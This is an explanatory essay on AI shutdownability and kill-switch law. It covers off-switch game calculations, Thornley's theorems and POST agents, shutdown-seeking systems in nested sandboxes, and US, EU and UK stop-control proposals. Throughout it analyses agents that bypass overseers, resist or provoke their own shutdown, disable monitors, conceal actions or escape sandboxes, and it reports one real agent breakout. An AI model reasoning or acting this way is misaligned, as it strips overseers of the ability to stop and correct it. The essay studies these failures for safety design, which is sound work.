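- Deferring to a manager who knows which case is true is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.

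Deferring is better by 4, the expected loss that the manager prevents. This result requires the manager's choice to depend on the quality of the order. If shutdowns were random, a 10% chance of one would reduce the value of waiting to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the agent would do better to act.

Real managers make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the manager makes the wrong choice, whichever case is true. The manager then allows a good order with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

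0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If the manager is wrong more often than that, the agent has a reason to go ahead alone, even though its only goal is to benefit the manufacturer.

The threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident, as the same calculation with other probabilities shows.

| Agent's estimate of the chance that the order is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a manager who never errs | Error rate below which deferring is better |
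|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | None; deferring can at best tie |

This is probably the most serious weakness of the design, because a stop matters most when the agent is confident and wrong. An agent that has misread the unit and is 99% sure it is right will bypass a manager it expects to be wrong 5% of the time. Sometimes an agent should disregard the person, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But the car would disregard the toddler by the same reasoning that leads the mistaken purchasing agent to bypass its manager.

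A fixed error rate is also a crude assumption, since people are more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the chance that the person allows an action to 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means the person is less reliable. If β is 10, the manager would wrongly stop the good steel order 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 5.4, still more than acting.

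Designers cannot solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer but made it worse at its work, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

In their model, the off switch is also the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide. If the purchasing agent could check the unit itself, it could place only good orders and earn the full 8, while deferring to a fallible manager would still earn 8 − 12e.

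### When the person and the machine know different things

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality. The robot's choice depends on only five summary statistics, so an engineer could try to predict whether a robot will defer by estimating them.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows u. Each side sees only part of the situation, so the robot may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the purchasing agent has read a supplier's message showing that the order is certainly worth 10, but cannot pass the message on. To the manager, the order looks like a loss on average, and the manager would sensibly stop it, so deferring is worth 0 while acting is worth 10.

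More information does not always make the agent more willing to defer. Learning more makes the manager a better judge, which favours deferring, but an agent that learns more may have less need of the manager's judgement. Letting the agent send the manager a short signal can also reduce deference, because the agent then knows better how the manager will respond. Since both share the same aim in this game, more information never lowers the value they can achieve together, even if it makes the agent defer less. But a dependable stop control requires the agent to defer even when it expects a better result from not deferring.

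*Human Control* (2023) counts a shutdown problem as solved if the agent's average value to people is at least 0, the value of being switched off. The purchasing agent in the first example could bypass the manager and still meet this standard, because acting at once is worth 4 on average.

Uncertainty about the details also helps only if the agent has the right aim. A robot that is trying to please a person has reason to consult that person when it is unsure how, but being unsure how to win at chess gives it no such reason. Cullen and colleagues add the practical objection that many proposals in this field are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on current agents. They name three exceptions, which do not include the off-switch game.

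### Three theorems about useful agents

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems that suggest why these properties are hard to combine. In the theorems, an agent "prefers" one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, regardless of what, if anything, is going on inside it.

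According to one theorem, under six conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will always try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers the button to be pressed will always try to cause a press. Most of the conditions are mild. For example, the agent has to think at least one step ahead and prefer better chances of outcomes it likes. People are most likely to dispute the condition that the agent cares about the result of tampering with the button and not about the tampering itself.

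An agent could escape this by having no preference about the button, but Thornley's next theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have one. He imagines an agent that makes between 0 and 5 discoveries in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more discoveries to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 5 discoveries and a long run with 3. It prefers a long run with 4 to a long run with 3, so it must also prefer the long run with 4 to the short run with 5. Each short run can therefore match at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

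The remaining theorem concerns what an agent would give up to avoid being shut down. Disabling a button takes time and computing power that the agent could use for its task, which might discourage it. But a useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover no facts now and 101 in the next step than 50 now and none in the next. If somebody plans to shut it down after the first step, the same preference implies that it would give up all 50 facts to stay on and discover the 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Developers could train an impatient agent, but it would be worse at any job that requires planning.

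The most natural solution is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the training had worked. Developers might penalise an agent for blocking a person's path to the button until it stopped. The agent might have learned to leave the button alone in general, or only to keep that path clear. In the second case, it could still talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy or ask another agent to interfere. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent meets a much larger opportunity than any it met in training.

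### What a request to stop tells the agent

Thorstad thinks the theorems leave out something important: people usually ask an agent to shut down before they press the button. His dog would rather eat something disgusting in the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's general preference differs from its preference after a request. Thornley's theorem describes general preferences, whereas the safety question is how an agent behaves after a request.

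A request to stop could change the agent's choice by giving it evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, as in the off-switch game, especially if the person explains why. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer not to defy an explicit request, even when the physical results are the same. That preference would violate Thornley's condition about tampering, so his theorem would no longer apply.

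Thorstad and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Thorstad examines whether these arguments establish that advanced AI threatens human existence, and he is right that they need further assumptions about how little the agent cares for people. Thornley wants assurance that the agent will accept a stop even if training has given it the wrong goals. An argument that relies on the agent caring about people's wishes assumes that training has at least partly succeeded, while the safeguard Thornley wants is meant to work without that assumption.

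### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's own proposal drops completeness, a condition that two of his theorems depend on. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If an agent is exactly indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option makes it prefer that option. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents that still lack a preference after such an improvement.

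His everyday example is ice cream. Somebody may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. People often choose like this, but no set of numerical scores can represent it, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint while one of them scored higher than the other.

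POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent from start to shutdown. A POST agent prefers better work to worse when two trajectories have the same length. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are, and picks between them at random. Its other preferences hardly affect whether it accepts a stop. Even Thornley's test case, an agent whose only goal is paperclips, should not give anything up to stay on.

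The proposal has to extend from known run lengths to uncertain ones, because a deployed agent usually cannot choose its shutdown time outright and can only make some times more likely. Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions, leads to neutrality, which means that the agent will not sacrifice anything to change these probabilities. It behaves roughly like a person who is absolutely certain that they cannot affect when they die.

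Suppose the purchasing agent has an even chance of running until Friday, when its work would be worth 5 points, or until the end of the month, when its work would be worth 10. It could cut the chance of a Friday shutdown to 10%, but the effort would take 1 point off the value of its work.

| | Work if it stops on Friday | Work if it stops at the end of the month | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
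| Leave the shutdown time alone | 5 | 10 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 |
| Spend effort on staying on | 4 | 9 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 |

An ordinary agent compares 7.5 with 8.5 and spends the effort to change the shutdown time. A neutral agent compares 5 with 4 and 10 with 9, finds that the effort would make its work worse in either case, and leaves the shutdown time alone.

The same table illustrates the drawback of neutrality. Suppose the Friday shutdown would come from a failing power supply and the effort would go into a backup battery. The owner would want the agent to make that effort, but a neutral agent has no more reason to prevent an accident than to resist an order. The owner would have to take such precautions or assign them to the agent as part of its work, and assigning them would mean judging carefully which ways of staying on count as maintenance.

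Thorstad uses a small simulated world to criticise this loss of performance. An agent in this world collects coins, and pressing a delay button lets it run for longer and collect two coins instead of one. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a POST agent does so only about half the time. Even if designers placed a thousand more coins within reach of the longer run, the POST agent would still press the button only half the time.

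Thornley answers that such a clear choice between run lengths should be uncommon in deployment, where every option usually leaves some chance of each length. A neutral agent then works as well as it can without trying to change those chances. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether this makes agents useful in the ordinary sense. Their experiments measure usefulness by comparing an agent only with the best possible performance for the run length it chose, so the coins it missed by choosing a shorter run do not count against it.

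Another objection is that such an agent could be exploited. Somebody with the ice-cream preferences above might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. A clever agent might notice this danger and fill the gaps in its preferences, losing the property that makes it safe. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing the second swap. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices constrain present ones in this way, but an engineer only needs an agent that does it.

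### What the newest training results add

Cullen and colleagues try to train POST agents by lowering the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same run length. In their October 2026 tests, they also measured how randomly the language models chose between run lengths. Their neutrality score is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length and 1 for an agent that splits its choices evenly between two.

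| Language model | Neutrality after ordinary-reward training | Neutrality after POST training | Usefulness after POST training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.993 |

For comparison, an agent that chose one length 70% of the time would score 0.88, and one that chose it about 83% of the time would score 0.65. The training clearly changed the models' choices on kinds of task that were absent from training, and it barely reduced their usefulness by this measure.

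Cullen and colleagues also trained simpler agents to collect coins in small simulated worlds. On new worlds, the POST agents were 11% or 17% more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The ordinary agents did better on the worlds they had trained on. This is probably because rewarding varied choices stopped the POST agents from fitting the training worlds too closely.

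It is less clear whether the training would hold up in a much more capable agent that had acquired bad goals. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than good values, because it is a simple property and developers can observe how long each run lasted. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that instilling it robustly might prove just as hard, which would make it a poor fallback, and they plan to compare the two. POST also only keeps a stop usable, so a neutral agent whose goal is to make paperclips will keep making them until somebody notices and switches it off.

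*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these ideas in one game, where a robot can defer to a person, block its own shutdown or cause it. The combination makes sense because uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer, while incomplete preferences could limit the damage if it stops deferring. Non-Archimedean utilities are scales of value on which no amount of one good can outweigh another, so that no quantity of steel, for instance, could justify ignoring a stop command.

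### Shutdown as the goal

Russell wrote that "more or less" any definite objective would lead a machine to preserve itself. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers an exception, an AI system given the primary goal of being shut down. Jarryd Martin and colleagues discussed the idea in 2016, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson developed it in 2025.

An AI system could be given the goal of shutting itself down, so that it does useful work only because shutting down is difficult. Its instructions might make shutdown its first goal and helping its users its second, to pursue if it fails at the first. Alternatively, people might promise to shut it down once it has done a task well. A weak system would keep working because it could not shut itself down, but one that became dangerously capable would find a way to do so. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve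 that opens when the pressure gets too high.

He proposes two sandboxes (closed computing environments), one inside the other, to make the valve open early enough. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape from it. Just outside it is a simple, fast shutdown button. The outer sandbox is as strong as engineers can make it. If the designers worry about the system gaining free access to the internet, they can set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as anybody visits. A system that gains the ability to open web pages, or to persuade a person to open one, can achieve its main goal at once and has no reason to do anything else with that ability.

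The goal needs careful wording. A system whose only goal is to press the button might press it without shutting down, then gather resources to make sure it has been pressed. A system whose only goal is to be off might shut down in a destructive way, or first launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Conitzer suggests giving the system the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down, quickly and with as little effect on the world as possible. But he accepts that training may not produce exactly the goal the designers wrote.

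A more basic worry is that the system might provoke people into switching it off. Thornley's theorem predicts that an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause it, and people are most likely to stop a system that is misbehaving. Suppose the purchasing agent values shutdown at 100 points and a good month's purchasing at 10. If it works normally, there is a 5% chance that staff will shut it down, so working is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5 points. If ordering a warehouse full of useless steel would get it switched off 90% of the time, doing so is worth 0.90 × 100 = 90 points. The agent would therefore order the steel, causing the kind of emergency that the stop control is meant to end.

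A promise to shut the agent down after good work reduces this temptation, provided the agent trusts the promise and can't get shut down sooner by causing trouble. The nested sandboxes also help, because pressing a nearby button is easier than causing a disaster. The danger remains when a system cannot escape the inner sandbox but can do enough harm through its ordinary work to make people shut it down. The purchasing agent, for example, could order too much steel without any extraordinary ability. Conitzer argues that in similar cases the inner sandbox is too strong and the designers should add another way out. For an agent with a company bank account, they might have to make shutdown so easy that the agent never buys anything.

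A system might work well for years, until people depended on it, and then find an exit and leave them without it. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that a system either finds at once or never finds. A system might also waste effort looking for an exit, but he thinks designers can set up its incentives so that it soon does better by giving up the search and working.

He sets out what a proof of safety would need, and describes the assumptions as strong:

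- For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system whose ability lies between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That system does escape and press the button immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous system, because an earlier one would have shut itself down and ended the series. The second assumption fails if abilities jump suddenly between one model and the next. The last depends entirely on people. A company whose valuable new system keeps switching itself off could study why, or it could strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system. Each time it strengthened the sandbox, the next system would have to be more capable before it could switch itself off.

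## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

The riders who passed Steven McCluskey on the Massachusetts escalator could clearly see the danger and were allowed to press the working stop button beside them, but nobody was responsible for pressing it. Perez argues that stopping is a legal and institutional practice, and that the phrase "kill switch" wrongly makes it sound purely technical. On this view, a switch is of little use until somebody has the authority to use it, enough evidence to justify doing so and a duty to act on that evidence.

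Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent starts repeating a steel order late on a Saturday night. A supplier's night clerk sees the same order arrive nine times. The technician on call at the manufacturer could end the agent's session but doesn't know how much steel the factory needs. The purchasing manager knows but is asleep. The orders may well continue until Monday because the information and access needed to stop the agent are split among these three people.

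### Four questions about any stop

Perez breaks the problem into four questions. For the purchasing agent, the answers might look like this.

| Question | Perez's term | Possible answer on Saturday night |
|---|---|---|
| What can people interrupt? | Technical affordances | The agent's session, its access to payments, the rented machine |
| Who may interrupt it? | Interruption authority | The technician may end the session, but only the finance director may ask the bank to freeze the account |
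| What evidence justifies it? | Epistemic triggers | Three identical orders within an hour, or spending above a set limit |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Epistemic standing | The purchasing manager's, and the supplier's clerk's if company policy lets the technician act on an outside call |

A company can choose a sensible trigger for stopping an AI system and still ignore the person who sees it occur. If a technician may act only on an alarm from the company's own software, they cannot stop the system in response to a clerk's phone call, however accurate it is.

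How strong the evidence should be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the system really is doing harm, H the harm that a stop would then prevent, and C the cost of a stop that turns out to be needless. Stopping is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (H + C).

Suppose halting the purchasing agent needlessly would cost $1,000, and failing to halt it when something is wrong would cost $99,000. The technician should then end the session if there is more than a 1% chance that something is wrong. If the only way to stop the agent were to withdraw the developer's model from every customer, at a cost of $9.9 million, the threshold would be about 99%. A single legal standard of evidence for all stops would therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

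Perez's review of AI incidents only partly supports his emphasis on law. He had two language models from different laboratories code the incidents independently, using rules he had set in advance. In the informational, economic and societal cases where a stop was possible but nobody made one, what was missing was mostly legal authority or an institution to exercise it. In cases involving physical harm or agents, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop. Judging what would have stopped a past incident involves some guesswork, but the result suggests that authority is not the main thing missing for the systems that worry Perez most. His proposals allow for this, since they begin with a legal duty to maintain a means of stopping an agent at every point where somebody could halt it.

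### What existing law requires

Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Other articles partly settle who should act. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. But the Act leaves open how companies should coordinate when each controls only part of a system. The purchasing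 agent would probably fall outside these rules, because the Act's high-risk uses are mostly things like hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

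In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to describe in advance the conditions for doing so. The definition covered training, the model itself and modified versions of it, but only where the developer controlled them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses.

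The US Congress has passed no law on stopping AI systems. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed a week before the government's June 2026 order to Anthropic, recognises the risks of frontier models and agents but does not specify who may halt them. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licences for new models. State laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but give officials no power to interrupt a running system.

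The federal government has held back leading models in other ways. It used export-control law against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to delay releasing GPT 5.6. OpenAI complied under protest, although the request was based only on voluntary agreements.

Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's objection, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that Washington can exert sweeping control over frontier AI on national-security grounds, but no clear body of law settles when it should do so or what standard it must meet. The June order supports his argument. According to Perez, the government did not publish the order, state its legal basis or disclose a specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence justified it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through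 a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a statutory process. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), notes that nothing now requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervening. It cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, compares it to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. The comparison has a legal precedent. Perez recounts that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed.

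The sponsors' draft of 13 July, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes that system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

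A system is covered if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power at current cloud prices. The draft exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would update the definitions every year. Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure ordinary businesses that use AI.

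The manufacturer would therefore have no duties under the bill. Its purchasing agent could be stopped at several levels, but the bill would secure little more than the ability to stop the developer's model service. Perez would also give the authorities an emergency power over the underlying infrastructure. TechTarget reports that some companies are dealing with part of the problem by writing provisions that resemble kill switches into their contracts with AI suppliers.

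A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from processing requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the whole system down.

Suspending a pattern of use could be the most valuable of these in practice. A developer might, for example, block agents that scan other companies' networks and leave everyone else connected. This would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the order singled out users by nationality rather than by activity.

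When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

The draft requires companies to have these controls but not to use them unless the government orders it. A company that discovers a serious incident has to report it within 15 days, but it doesn't have to stop the model. The Secretary has no duty to act either, since the draft provides only that the Secretary "may" issue an order. If Perez is right that nobody stopped the system in most harmful incidents, the lack of a duty to stop a model could matter as much as the lack of a stop control.

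### What would justify an order

The Secretary may order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The draft lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
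- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Some invented cases show how these definitions might work for a covered system in ordinary use.

| Case | Covered incident? |
|---|---|
| A trading agent mistakenly loses $10 million a minute | Yes, after about ten minutes, when the damage reaches $100 million |
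| A purchasing agent orders $2 million too much steel because of a wrong unit | Probably not, since the loss is too small and the agent is pursuing the intended goal badly |
| A coding agent disables a monitor that slows it down, but does no other harm | Yes, because subverting a monitor counts whatever the damage |
| A user finds wording that gets a model past its safeguards | Probably not, because the user and not the model got round the restriction |

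The trading case also shows that a government order can come too late. Knight Capital's router did most of its damage within 45 minutes, and three senior officials could hardly have consulted one another and decided in that time. So the company itself has to be ready to stop a fast runaway.

The draft sets a higher standard of evidence for an emergency order than for the milder measures that the Secretary has to consider. Those measures require evidence of a credible risk, whereas an order requires an incident that has already happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another supporter, said the bill lets the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm", which is broader than the draft's wording on orders. Waiting until an incident is certain makes sense only if a needless stop would do far more harm than a stop might prevent. The draft reduces this problem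 by counting warning signs such as concealment as incidents, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for deaths or large losses.

Those warning signs may be hard to prove. An official would have to decide, for example, whether a gap in a model's logs was concealment or a software fault. Much of the evidence would be on the company's own computers. The Secretary could demand documents and testimony, but would first have to know that something was wrong. In July, OpenAI needed four days to trace an attack to its own agents. If a company needed that long and then took the full 15 days to report the attack, the Secretary might not hear from it for 19 days.

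The draft also gives victims, employees and outside researchers no right to request an order or to have their evidence considered, even though it was the victim, Hugging Face, that detected the July intrusion. By contrast, California's rules let any refinery employee recommend a shutdown. The draft also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws. This protects trade secrets, but it would leave independent experts dependent on the Secretary's report to Congress to check the grounds for an order. Perez proposes instead that supervising authorities and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to see the evidence.

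### What happens after an order

An order has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data it records about its own operation), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance by audit, remote data or inspection. Preserving the weights protects the evidence and allows the service to return if the order proves mistaken. But somebody could also run the preserved weights again, so the company would need to guard them.

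The draft does not cover restarting. It sets no expiry date for an order and no test the company must pass before resuming service. Perez notes that current provisions on stopping AI almost entirely omit the kind of staged reopening that Anthropic's models went through.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Obeying first is sensible in a real emergency, and a decision within about a week would be quick compared with the 18 days that Anthropic's customers went without access in June. But the official who issued the order would also decide whether to reconsider it, and the bill gives customers who depend on the model no appeal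 of their own.

Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the higher rate, fines would add up to a year's revenue in 25 days for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but would take almost seven years to do so for one that earns $50 billion. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which might deter a rich company more than the fine.

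Another clause could weaken the penalties, because a violation that results from a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose stop control failed during an emergency if it repaired the control three weeks later. The draft requires no drills that would reveal such a defect earlier, although the Secretary's rules might require them.

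Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Tests that go wrong and weights that anyone can download

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the June order against Anthropic and the July attack on Hugging Face. The draft probably would not have authorised an order in either case. The June case began with a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, which is probably not a covered incident. The draft also leaves the Commerce Department free to use export controls again without meeting the bill's requirements for proportionality and review.

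The July attack began in a test, and the draft excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion makes sense because red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Without an exclusion, every successful test for sabotage could be reportable, and companies might test less. But the draft does not make clear when a test ends. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once OpenAI's agents reached the open internet. The company's lawyer could reply that the agents were still in a structured test, a term the draft does not define separately. An amendment could settle this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

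The bill may not cover a model that no customer can use yet, because it defines a covered company as one that makes the system available to a third party. If so, a developer could run a dangerous unreleased model on its own servers without maintaining a stop control for it, even though new abilities may first cause trouble during the developer's tests and internal work.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published in Lawfare, Klonick (2026) draws a different lesson from the July breach. She argues that the real problem is self-serving hype that steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, rather than an AI system going rogue. She has some support, since the bill's sponsors cite an incident that its testing exclusion may leave uncovered. But the attack was real and hit a company that had nothing to do with the test, which is a good reason to want a better-worded rule.

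The draft is also unclear about open-weight models. A company that only publishes weights for others to download is probably not covered, because a download is not obviously a hosted service or anything similar. A company that publishes weights and also sells access to the same model would have to be able to stop its own service. It is less clear whether its duty to be able to "shut down such technology" would extend to copies on other people's computers. If it did, no developer could comply after releasing the weights, so the bill would in effect ban the companies it covers from releasing them. Otherwise, a company could fully obey an order while downloaded copies kept running.

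SB 1047 avoided this ambiguity by covering only copies the developer controlled. The U.S. House draft instead requires the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies make weights available. In August, Lieu spoke about the danger from "advanced closed-weight models", which suggests he was mainly thinking of hosted systems. A cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model could also be covered if it earned enough from it.

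### The case against the bill

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, Klaassen and Frazier argued that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the proposed kill switches, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified. The House draft names an official and a procedure, so the complaint about who decides applies to it less than to the June order. The doubts about released weights support the complaint about what a switch would shut off.

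Their worry about justification seems the most serious. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario requires only that a system pursue an unintended goal, with no minimum level of harm. A chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned it high scores in training could arguably meet this definition. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown in such a case, but a government that wanted to pressure a company would still have grounds to begin the process.

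A critic writing in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, wants Congress to reject the bill because mandatory controls could add weaknesses to digital infrastructure. The critic compares it with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that was designed to let officials recover the keys. The critic argues that red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability would reduce more risk, once the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation finishes its security standards for agents.

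The comparison fits licensed chips better than hosted models. A developer can already withdraw a hosted model, and the bill would not give the government direct access to the developer's controls. But a control that can cut off every customer at once is a tempting target for an attacker or a disgruntled employee. The draft does not require companies to protect that control, so the Secretary's rules would need to.

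*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision, since US officials could not lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly. This criticism applies to any account that treats authority as the main problem.

### Britain's last-resort power

In Britain, members of both Houses of Parliament have proposed a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. The clause, as set out in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system it runs.

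The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This standard would let the government act before a catastrophe, but only after the networks had been compromised in some way. It would also cover people who misuse an AI system, whereas the American draft concentrates on what the system itself does.

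Sobel's clause fills several of the gaps in the American draft. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel for receiving it, and hold regular exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and act to prevent another. The Secretary of State would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If the government intervened to enforce the rules, for example by closing premises or switching off systems, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

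The clause is weaker on proportionality, because it provides for a shutdown but no milder steps. Most of the details would also depend on regulations that ministers had not yet written and could choose not to write.

The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the House of Lords. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, he called it a "vital safety net" that would give Britain a democratically accountable way to halt a runaway system before it compromised critical national infrastructure. He stressed that the government would use it only as a last resort. He also proposed giving Britain's AI Security Institute inspection and enforcement powers, which could give ministers evidence that did not come from the companies.

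Andy Burnham's government rejected the last-resort power on 11 September 2026 (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (reproduced in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States. The proposal can still proceed through Parliament, but the government's opposition makes it unlikely to become law.

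The government's reason is a good argument against expecting Britain to stop a dangerous model worldwide, but a weaker one against what Clement-Jones and Sobel proposed. They wanted to protect British infrastructure, and Sobel's clause would have covered data centres as well as access to models. The power would have been limited, as most emergency powers are, but if a runaway agent were operating from a data centre in Britain, the existence of other copies abroad would be a poor reason to leave that one running.

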